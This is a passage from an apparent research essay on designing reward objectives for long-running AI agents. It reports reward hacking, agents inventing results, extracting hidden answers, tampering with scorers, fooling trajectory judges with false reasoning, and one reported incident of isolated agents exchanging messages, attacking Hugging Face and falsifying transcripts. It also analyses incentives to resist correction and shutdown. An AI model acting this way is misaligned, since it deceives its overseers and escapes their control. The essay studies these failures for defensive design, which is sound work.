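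Comparisons can also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the summed-reward model's predictions don't change. But when runs can differ in length, the shift can change which run scores best, as with Schwarz's long and short lives. Knox and colleagues suggest this is partly why researchers often give every run the same length. Regret avoids the problem because the shift changes which actions are best.

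When people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by summed reward, it can mistake each action's advantage for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to choose as the model assumes. That could make the fitted reward more accurate, but it would be a strange solution if the designer wanted people's judgement because her formula had missed something.

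### Whole replies and conversations

Developers of language models mostly avoid summing scores over the parts of a reply. As Knox and colleagues point out, the best-known projects that trained language models on human preferences treated each reply as a single step. A person compares two complete replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply one score. Because that score is based on the full text, the model can give a low score to a reply whose conclusion contradicts its opening paragraph, even if both are well written.

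The choice between adding up scores and judging the whole also arises when a conversation has several replies. Suppose a tutoring agent helps a pupil with six problems. A rater who scores each reply separately might give 8 to a clear answer and 6 to a hint, so giving all six answers earns 48 and giving six hints earns 36. If only a pupil who got hints can then solve a seventh problem alone, a rater who reads the whole conversation may rate the hints higher. The first rater could also have scored each hint by how much she expected it to teach, but rewarding expected benefits carries the risks described by Marklund and colleagues.

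### What one score per run costs

A single score for a long run contains little information about which steps earned it. Suppose the score is the number of steps that went well, and each of 200 steps goes well half the time, independently of the others. To find out whether one step matters, a program can compare runs in which that step went well with runs in which it didn't. The true difference is 1 point, but chance in the other 199 steps moves the score by about 7 points in either direction. It takes about 800 runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 36 runs if there are only ten steps. A learning algorithm can use each run to adjust many steps at once, so it doesn't need 800 new runs for every step, but each step's effect is still harder to detect in longer runs.

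Longer runs also take judges longer to read. Christiano and colleagues' contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. If a reviewer needed an hour to read two research runs, the same number would take 700 hours. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time.

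A single score for a clip doesn't show how much each step contributed, which helps to explain why so many systems are additive inside. By assuming that the clip's score is a sum, the program can divide it among the steps. Fan and colleagues' large but uneven gains from adding step scores suggest that this information can be valuable, but they don't show how valuable it is in general. According to *SP3O* (2026), researchers commonly use short segments, but nobody has justified or examined in theory whether they work better than full-length trajectories.

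A compromise is to score a research agent once for each question it finishes or abandons, since value can add up across questions even when it doesn't add up across the hours spent on each one.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* divides a judge's verdict into criteria. For a medical question, these might include naming the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor. A language model checks each criterion, and if all the weights are positive, the score is

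$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the checker considers it met and 0 otherwise. A criterion can concern the whole run, such as "later experiments use earlier results", so a rubric can be holistic over time. It is additive over criteria, however, so an agent can make up for a serious fault by meeting several easy criteria, and any fault that no criterion mentions costs it nothing.

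In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong checker. They compared the checker's decisions with those of three leading models. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the checker had newly credited. The table gives the share of these that all three leading models rejected.

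| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak checker, most of the newly credited improvements were therefore false. After step 200, the model trained with this checker lost a quarter of its gain on a separate medical benchmark, while the model trained with the strong checker kept improving. In about a third of the errors, the checker credited an answer that met a criterion only in part. In another third, it credited something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Before combining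 several checkers to remove errors, a designer should therefore find out whether they all make the same ones.

Better checking doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the strong checker, judges with the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate, concise and relevant. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and the gains on the rubric came with longer answers, so the judges without a rubric were probably not just following that bias. But the comparison makes those judges look more reliable than they would if a model had been trained against their verdicts. It also covered only single answers, and a rubric for a long agent run would have even more to cover.

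Two recent proposals are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step so the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. With either method, someone still has to notice what the rubric leaves out.

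### Persuasive accounts

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise averages out over many judgements, but bias doesn't. If a judge favours confident writing, training can raise the score by making the agent write more confidently, which may be easier than improving its work. In the paper's terms, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias part of the score.

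A judge of whole trajectories often reads the agent's own account of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) collected 800 runs of agents that used websites and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the error with the original reasoning, but marked the run as a success when the rewritten reasoning said the agent had chosen the right date.

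False claims of progress had the largest effect. For two of the nine judges, they raised the acceptance rate for failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. Changing only the style, for example by making the reasoning sound more competent, usually added 5 to 10 points. Judges that used the screenshots better were harder to fool.

A judge that can be misled gives the agent a strong incentive to make false claims. Suppose an agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and its judge accepts every success and 10 per cent of failures. The judge then passes 37 per cent of runs. If false claims lead the judge to accept 35 per cent of failures, it passes 54.5 per cent of runs. To reach the same pass rate through better work, the agent would have to raise its real success rate from 30 to about 49 per cent.

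Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly helped, reducing the effect of false claims from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for two judges that were more robust. When judges resisted manipulation better, they often also recognised fewer real successes. The researchers instructed a model to write the misleading accounts, so the experiment measures how easily judges can be fooled, not how often training would teach an agent to fool them.

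Judges can also err when a trajectory contains no false claims. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several biases in comparing trajectories, such as preferring the longer one even if the extra steps add nothing, or missing a wrong value that an agent passed to a tool. The first bias would let agents exploit the judge by padding, as they could with step scores, even though no scores are being added up.

All these weaknesses directly affect holistic scoring because they come from the judge's reading of a run. If a program only compared the booked date with 30 March, the agent's description of its click would not change the score. But that kind of check can't be used when the goal is a coherent piece of research.

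### Exploits that work on any scorer

Some shortcuts work whether the objective is additive or holistic. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks, such as searching service logs and speeding up programs, that could be solved honestly or by taking shortcuts. The rate of shortcuts ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent across the models. Of two DeepSeek models with the same underlying design, V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6 per cent, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent. Other differences in their training could have contributed. These models are now old, so the rates matter less than the kinds of shortcut and the conditions that encouraged them.

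In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It found that the automatic check required only a report with the right entries and a model file, so it invented plausible results and submitted an empty file. A judge who read the whole run could have noticed that the agent never trained anything. Other agents copied answers from files the scorer had left accessible or changed the code that measured their performance. Reading the run can expose these shortcuts too, if the record is complete.

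Exploits became more common when the work was long or difficult. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at five tasks, the first length to include a step that the scorer checked against hidden data. Thaman argues that shortcuts became more attractive because the agent could no longer verify its own work. All 13 models also took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, including two Claude models that had taken none on the standard versions. A long run judged only at the end, by standards the agent can't check, resembles these conditions. Thaman's scorers were programs, though, so we don't yet know whether the effect carries over to trajectory judges.

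Protecting the scorer with stricter checks, restricted file access and some randomised intermediate results cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate stayed at about 83 per cent. Asking agents to behave seems to help less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and counted 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 points. Because the shortcuts were planted, the 57.1 per cent figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

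Evaluators face the same problem when they measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

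| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The cheating exploited the tasks and their tests, so the estimates are not evidence against holistic scoring. If anything, they show why scoring only the result is not enough. The final answers in the first and last rows are the same, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because of how the model obtained those answers. Someone has to examine the run to tell a legitimate solution from one obtained by cheating, and any cheating they miss will raise the estimate.

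Agents may respond by attacking the record of the run. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which agents had to break into software through a known weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

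The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into the software. But they believed that a model would read their transcripts and check how they had obtained the codes, so many of their projects aimed to make cheating look legitimate, including by falsifying transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All these cases were small tests, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

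The actual scorer checked only the code, so the attack itself is evidence about scoring in general. The attempts to falsify transcripts are more relevant to trajectory judges, because the agents made them in response to a judge they thought existed. Because they believed in that judge, the agents thought an easy shortcut was useless, and METR saw no sign that they found a general way around the check during the period it studied. But the belief also gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence a judge would need. A designer who relies on a trajectory judge therefore has to keep the record of actions and results where the agent can't change it, and have the judge check the agent's account against that record.

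## Making coherence of aims part of the objective

Someone who reads the sustained research run can see that the hours of work form a connected whole. To reward this in training, a designer has to specify what the judge or scoring program should look for. It could check whether the agent's later actions build on its earlier ones, whether its stated aims match its conduct, or whether it makes the same choices when the run is repeated or the question is reworded. Researchers have tried to measure all three in language models. Repeatable choices are the easiest to measure, but they are the weakest evidence of whether an agent's actions serve a connected set of purposes.

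### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When an AI system fails, it may be pursuing a wrong goal consistently, or it may be acting in ways that serve no goal at all. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the second condition being a "hot mess" and suggested that more intelligent agents might suffer from it more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They give a model the same question many times and divide its average error into two parts:

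$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, over all questions $i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues apply the same division to the probabilities a model gives each option. For programming tasks, they apply it to the list of tests each attempt passes.

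They usually ran each question at least 30 times, on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer half showed more error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

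*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that by this definition a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything are both extremely coherent. A model that almost never errs can also count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. The "Hot Mess" team accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

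That name also shows why the measure can't stand in for coherence of aims. A research agent that opened the same six questions in every run, and dropped them every time, would fail consistently and get a perfect score of 0. A designer can still use the measure to judge whether a long run needs correction along the way. But if the training objective is wrong, making the agent more consistent will make it exploit the objective more reliably. Hägele and colleagues share this worry and expect errors from a badly specified objective to dominate as capable models eliminate the other kinds.

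A comment under the critique offers a definition closer to what our designer wants. An agent is more coherent the less it could gain by slightly rearranging its existing activities, and the more those activities make sense as work towards the same purpose. The commenter thinks Google is less coherent by this definition than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. The scattered research run scores poorly, because spending the same six hours on one question would probably have produced a result. But to calculate the loss, the designer has to know what the rearranged run would be worth, which the measure of coherence was supposed to help determine.

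### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models develop coherent values as they get larger. In a large set of forced choices between outcomes, larger models had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put this to a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. A model then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. If $p_t$ is how often version $t$ wins against a given alternative, a coherent model should satisfy

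$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

The score is the share of the 3,000 resulting curves that never fall. This test is strict, since one small dip fails a curve. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so coherence did not always increase with model size.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that future work could use their framework as a reward signal for training more coherent agents. The score above would be easy to exploit if it were used alone. Because each comparison is repeated with the options reversed, a model that ignored the content and always chose the first option would win exactly half the trials at every level. Its curves would all be flat, and since a flat curve never falls, it would score 100 per cent. Another of their tests, in which the model chooses between two versions of the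 same outcome in both orders, would catch this model because it would be right only half the time.

Even consistent preferences may have little to do with what a model works towards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that a fitted utility function predicted 94.4 per cent of their models' choices. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. The prize was sometimes an outcome the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know the prizes compared pieces written for high-ranked prizes with pieces written for low-ranked ones.

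| Comparison | How often the first version won | Model–task pairs with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |

The second row rules out the explanations that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't tell better work from worse. Prizes the models had probably learned to regard as harmful also made their work worse, so the models did not ignore the prize. But each task was a single piece of writing with an imaginary sponsor, so we don't know what would happen in a long run with real consequences.

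*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's *stated* preferences, the principles it gives in reply to general questions, from its *revealed* preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the match between them depends heavily on the permitted answers. When models could give neutral answers to the general questions, the match with their forced choices improved substantially. When they could also stay neutral in concrete situations, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. If a designer rewarded this match, an agent's score would therefore depend partly on which answers the questionnaire allowed. The agent could also score higher by stating vague principles, which are easier to live up to than precise ones.

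### Keeping an aim through a long run

Measures of *goal drift* come closer to measuring coherence of aims because they follow one aim through a run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) mentions Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Most drift scores give one total, and *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that this hides at least two separate failures. In *commitment drift*, the aim disappears from the text the agent is working from. In *binding drift*, the aim is still there, but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. A research agent with binding drift might still write that it is testing the first sample while running every experiment on the second.

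An agent can also have a good reason to change its aim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for telling adaptation from drift. An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives is adapting, while one that optimises for a misreading of its orders has drifted, but both have departed from their original plan. Some benchmarks now deliberately change the goal partway through, and their results show that an agent with a high success rate can still adjust slowly or do a lot of redundant work.

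### Scoring well without coherent aims

Suppose a designer rewards persistence directly by having the research agent declare an aim at the start and giving it 1 point for every hour that serves that aim.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds after hour 3 that its aim rests on a mistake, and takes up a better one | 3 |
| Finds the same mistake and carries on regardless | 6 |
| Declares a trivial aim, such as tidying the reference list, and spends six hours on it | 6 |
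| Declares an aim that almost any work would serve, such as "learn more about the field" | 6 |
| Accepts a new task from its supervisor after hour 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the supervisor | 6 |

The agent that learns from its mistake gets half as much as the one that ignores it, and the agent that accepts correction gets the least. Any objective that rewards sticking to an aim, even if it never mentions a supervisor, gives an agent a reason to resist someone who wants to change that aim and to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Limiting the agent's preferences to comparisons between runs of the same length would weaken its reason to avoid shutdown, but not its reason to resist a change of aim, since a supervisor can change the task without changing the length of the run.

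The designer could let the agent change its aim at any time and reward each hour of work that serves the current aim. Then the scattered run gets 6 points by declaring a new aim every hour. She could instead allow a change only when the agent records a good reason, but somebody has to decide which reasons are good. If a trajectory judge decides, the agent can learn to abandon difficult questions by writing reasons that the judge accepts.

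She could also set the aims herself, by giving the agent the question and judging the answer. This prevents the agent from choosing a trivial or vague aim. For many tasks this is enough, and the objective doesn't need to mention coherence. It is less useful when choosing and revising the question is part of the work, as it usually is in research.

### Preferences about the end and about the way there

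An agent that accepts correction needs to care about more than the final outcome. An AI system is *corrigible* if people can switch it off or change its goals without the system trying to stop them. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes argues that corrigibility is hard to combine with preferences that concern only *future states*, meaning how the world is after the agent has finished acting. An agent can also have preferences about what happens while it acts.

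An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to exchange an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to exchange that for a mushroom one, and another to go back to pineapple, and keeps switching. If she cares about which pizza she eats, she is wasting money. But she might only enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case she is getting what she pays for. Rohin Shah made the general point in 2018 that if preferences can be about whole histories of the world, any behaviour is optimal for some set of preferences.

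This undermines one definition of coherence of aims, that the agent acts as if it were maximising some utility. Every agent meets that definition. The scattered run maximises the number of questions opened, and a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility that rewards exactly those twitches. To make a test that some agents would fail, the designer has to restrict what the utility may depend on, which means deciding in advance what could count as a sensible aim.

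Byrnes wants to use the wider class of preferences to keep an agent correctable. In his sketch, an agent rates each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and chooses a plan that does well on both. The second idea concerns the whole course of events, so an agent that took control from people and returned it a century later would not satisfy it, though it would satisfy "the humans will end up in control".

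A commenter on the post found a problem with one way of specifying this. Suppose that when someone presses the off-switch, the agent gets a better score for turning off than for staying on. The score then depends on whether anyone presses the switch, so the agent has a reason to influence whoever might press it. People want the pressing to *cause* the shutdown. If nobody presses the switch, a score based only on the history can't reflect what the agent would have done if someone had, as with the robot that never reached the right room.

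In later comments on the post, a critic called the proposal far too abstract and asked for a toy environment in which someone writes "the humans remain in control" as a formula. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to write one. He said he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research must fail, not to offer a working plan. He has also become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

### Which kinds of objective favour power

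Another commenter argued against Byrnes that preferences over trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. The argument relies on results by Alex Turner (TurnTrout) about *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes instrumental convergence for power as roughly the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and so pursue it.

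A small example shows how the results work. An agent first decides whether to shut down. If it shuts down, its screen stays blank for the next three steps, whatever buttons it presses. If it stays on, it chooses at each of the three steps whether the screen shows red or green. We assign scores at random and ask how often the agent must stay on to get the best available score.

| What the score depends on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Random scores that favour staying on |
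|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| All the screens | 1 | 8 | 8 in 9 |
| All the screens and the agent's own actions | 8 | 8 | 1 in 2 |

The first row represents a sum of rewards because, if an agent ends up in one state for ever, its average reward per step depends only on that state. With ten steps instead of three, the second row rises to 1,024 in 1,025 while the first stays at 2 in 3. Turner therefore calls instrumental convergence strong for objectives over everything the agent observes and moderate for rewards attached to states. It is non-existent for objectives that also distinguish the agent's actions, because pressing buttons that do nothing in different orders then counts as different outcomes, and the best behaviour under a random objective of this kind would usually look like meaningless twitching.

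The second row gives designers a reason to be cautious about replacing a sum with a holistic objective. Dropping the restriction to sums makes keeping options open more valuable for most of the objectives that become possible. But designers don't choose objectives at random, and the particular objective matters more than its class. A reward for finishing long, connected projects gives the agent a direct reason to stay on, whether or not most other objectives do. The results also describe agents that choose optimally. Turner himself later warned against treating a reward function as the trained agent's goal, since rewards shape an agent's habits without necessarily becoming its goals.

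### Promoting openness openly

*After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, proposes an objective that gives most weight to how the agent acts now. Grietzer models it on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work builds on earlier good work and tends to lead to more. A mathematician with this standard values today's proof both in itself and for the mathematics it may lead to, and she promotes good mathematics by doing it. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", and he extends it to qualities such as kindness, honesty and openness. Someone who cares about honesty wants more of it, but doesn't lie to bring that about.

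Let $x(a)$ be a rating of how well action $a$ exemplifies the quality, and let $F(a)$ be the total rating that the agent expects its later actions to earn if it takes $a$. Grietzer describes the utility of an action as the sum of two bounded functions:

$$U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(F(a))$$

The bound on $g$ is tighter than the bound on $f$, so the future can never count as much as the present. He states this only in words. As a numerical example, let $x$ be openness, $f$ a rating from 0 to 10, and $g = 3(1 - e^{-F/50})$, which approaches 3 as $F$ grows.

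| Action | Openness now | Expected future openness, $F$ | Future term | Bounded utility | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the supervisor's questions fully | 9 | 20 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 29 |
| Answer briefly, and use the time to build a clear public log | 8 | 100 | 2.59 | 10.59 | 108 |
| Deceive the supervisor to win a position where the agent can be open for years | 1 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1,001 |

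The agent makes the small sacrifice and builds the log, but it refuses to deceive. An agent maximizing a plain sum would choose deception by a wide margin, and a larger $F$ would only widen it. An earlier version of the essay, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, equates the way of valuing Grietzer wants to avoid with additive utility. Under the bounded rule, no promised future gain can outweigh a loss of more than 3 points of present openness. If we set the bound on the future term to 0, the agent plans no further than its present action, much like an agent trained with MONA.

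This avoids the worst incentives of the persistence scheme. The designer chooses x, so the agent can't pick a trivial one. The agent gains nothing by sticking to a mistaken plan, and if x is corrigibility, it loses points as soon as it resists a correction. But an open or kind agent could still jump between six research questions, so those qualities don't make its aims coherent. For that, x has to be something like Tao's standard, under which work rates highly if it makes good use of earlier work and opens the way to more.

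The bound also makes the agent turn down some good bargains. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if a leading mathematician will do some long division by hand. Most mathematicians would accept, but if long division rates 1 as mathematics, an agent following the rule above would refuse for the same reason that it refuses to deceive. Grietzer uses the case to explain why he claims only that doing excellent mathematics and promoting it roughly match in ordinary circumstances.

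### Which qualities could work

The rule is only practical if x usually promotes itself. If open agents tend to earn trust and get more opportunities to be open, an agent loses little by refusing to deceive. If openness regularly gets agents replaced by secretive ones, the rule asks for a sacrifice at almost every step. Grietzer calls this the *material efficacy condition* and lists what it requires when trainers use reinforcement learning:

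- Rewarding actions with a high rating has to generalise, so that the agent also chooses such actions in situations it hasn't met.
- Acting well by the standard of x has to build up what the agent needs to continue. Someone could become a great actor by first becoming President of the United States and then using the fame. But there has to be a route of about the same value through acting itself, where good work in a regional theatre brings better directors and better parts.
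- The agent has to be able to keep improving at its job without losing x. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can always find new ways to be both nice and effective.
- The trained model has to provide the basis for a new judge of x that human experts consider better than the old one, and trainers have to be able to repeat this.

In the training sketch he derives from the list, a reward model, probably a language model, rates each action for x. The trainers reward high ratings but pass the total through a function that levels off, so the agent gains less from each addition to it. As with other curved functions of a total, the agent needs a record of the running total. The essay reports no experiment. In the earlier version, Grietzer says he is agnostic about whether ordinary rewards for high ratings would produce an agent that weighs present and future as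 his formula describes.

### Where a practice ends

Grietzer's own main doubt is about which actions count as part of an activity. An agent devoted to promoting mathematics mathematically should influence the future only by doing mathematics. But a human mathematician also picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these count as doing mathematics. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for papers or seize the Earth's resources for computing power. If the rating covers only the finished proof, it may miss the seizure of resources.

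Grietzer thinks such questions are difficult but not meaningless, and suggests separate standards for *support practices*, such as raising money, maintaining equipment or coaching. But an AI marriage therapist on Mars could still treat its couple with perfect care while stripping the Earth to become a better therapist. Grietzer answers that qualities such as kindness, honesty and respect aren't limited to any one practice and should govern everything an agent does. A designer would then have to rate every action, even picking up the pen, for several qualities at once, and decide what to do when they conflict. Grietzer leaves the question of how these qualities fit together for another occasion.

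### Circularity, redescription and a rating that can be fooled

A commenter on the earlier version called "promote x x-ingly" meaningless or tautological and expected it to end in circular arguments or an infinite regress. Grietzer replied by citing the two bounded functions. This reply works well for openness, because once a judge can rate how open an action is, the formula is not circular, and whether openness promotes itself is an empirical question.

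It is less complete for mathematics, where part of what makes work excellent is its relation to other excellent work. Grietzer suggests that something like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages, could partly explain how such a standard gets started. Circular definitions of this sort can have a definite solution. But if a rating depends mainly on these connections, an agent could score highly by writing a hundred trivial lemmas that all build on one another. The designer needs some independent check that at least some of the lemmas are worth having.

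Any conduct maximises some utility function, and Grietzer concedes that his agent can be described this way too, though the function would look unnatural. He defines a consequentialist as an agent whose utility for a history hardly changes if we alter its present action and hold everything else fixed. His own agent's utility changes a great deal. This distinction holds even when both agents are described as utility maximisers, and it matters in practice because only one of them deceives in the example above.

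The rating is a more serious weakness. The bound protects the designer against wild forecasts, because even an infinite overestimate of future openness adds less than 3 points, but nothing similar limits an error in the rating. If the judge rates the deceptive act 8 instead of 1, its utility is 11 and the agent chooses it, and any rating above about 7.6 is enough. The agents that misled judges with false accounts of their own actions show how such an error could arise, and an agent under training would have an incentive to produce it. Retraining the judge from the agent, as in Grietzer's last condition, could pass the error on unless the human experts notice it.

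An agent could also exploit the way the rule divides a run into actions. A single deception that rates 1 is unacceptable, but the agent might be able to mislead its supervisor in ten small steps that each rate 7, such as leaving out a detail or choosing a convenient average. If each step is expected to lead to a great deal of future openness, it has a utility of about 10, which narrowly beats the 9.99 for answering fully. The agent might also write a harmless-looking program today that sends a deceptive message tomorrow. Today's rating would cover only the writing of the program, and the deception would count only through the future term.

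A judge could prevent both by asking what each step is for and rating the ten omissions as parts of one deception. To do this, she would need to read the earlier steps and work out which purposes connect them. She would then be judging coherence of aims, and in this case she would have to stop the coherent plan.

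## Testing an objective for shortcuts, with a worked example

Every objective so far has had a shortcut, so a designer needs a way to search for shortcuts before training an agent that might find them. Theoretical results limit what she can prove about an objective, so she also has to test it.

### What theory allows

Ideally, she would prove that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues from the opening section rules this out for almost any proxy if the agent can follow any policy. The theorem also holds for any smaller set that contains a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. The nearly optimal policies form such a set, so considering only those doesn't help.

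The proof relies on additivity, meaning that a policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. Suppose a research agent divides its time between reading, experiments and idling. The proxy gives 1 for an hour of reading or experiments, the true reward gives 1 for reading and 2 for experiments, and both give 0 for idling. If the agent replaces two hours of experiments and one idle hour with three hours of reading, the proxy rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1. When two rewards rank policies differently, some small change like this always exists, and an agent that can raise or lower the probability of any action can make it. Because the weights are the same for every policy, two rewards that rank small changes to one policy the same way must rank all policies the same way.

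This proof doesn't cover holistic scores, because they aren't weighted sums of visit counts. But Skalse and colleagues also give a simpler argument that does, for agents that can toss a coin before a run and remember the result. Suppose both objectives are scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and they agree on which policies are best and worst. (If they disagree, they are already hackable.) Suppose also that some policy gets 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true objective. An agent that follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy and the true objective rank these two policies in opposite orders. The designer only has to average scores over runs for this argument to apply, and she can do that with whole-run scores too. A holistic objective may match her goal better than a sum does, but it is still hackable unless it ranks policies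 exactly as she would.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again without using linearity in the rewards. The proof compares the directions in which two objectives rise fastest. Unless these directions are the same at every policy, some small change to a policy raises one objective and lowers the other. The paper treats only discounted sums. However, the expected score of a run of limited length is also a smooth function of the action probabilities, so the argument should apply to holistic scores too.

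Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies, apart from one degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. For example, if three finished agents are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that scores them 1, 1 and 3 is unhackable because it never reverses their order. A designer choosing among five finished agents can check all ten pairs for reversals, but training searches far too many policies to check every pair.

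### How far a proxy can be pushed

A hackable proxy may still be useful, so the designer needs to know how hard she can optimise it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect proxies in small grids, trees and random environments, increasing the optimisation pressure in steps. In 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The effect was weaker in agents that planned less far ahead.

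They explain the fall in true reward geometrically. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training moves the agent through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this raises both at first. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

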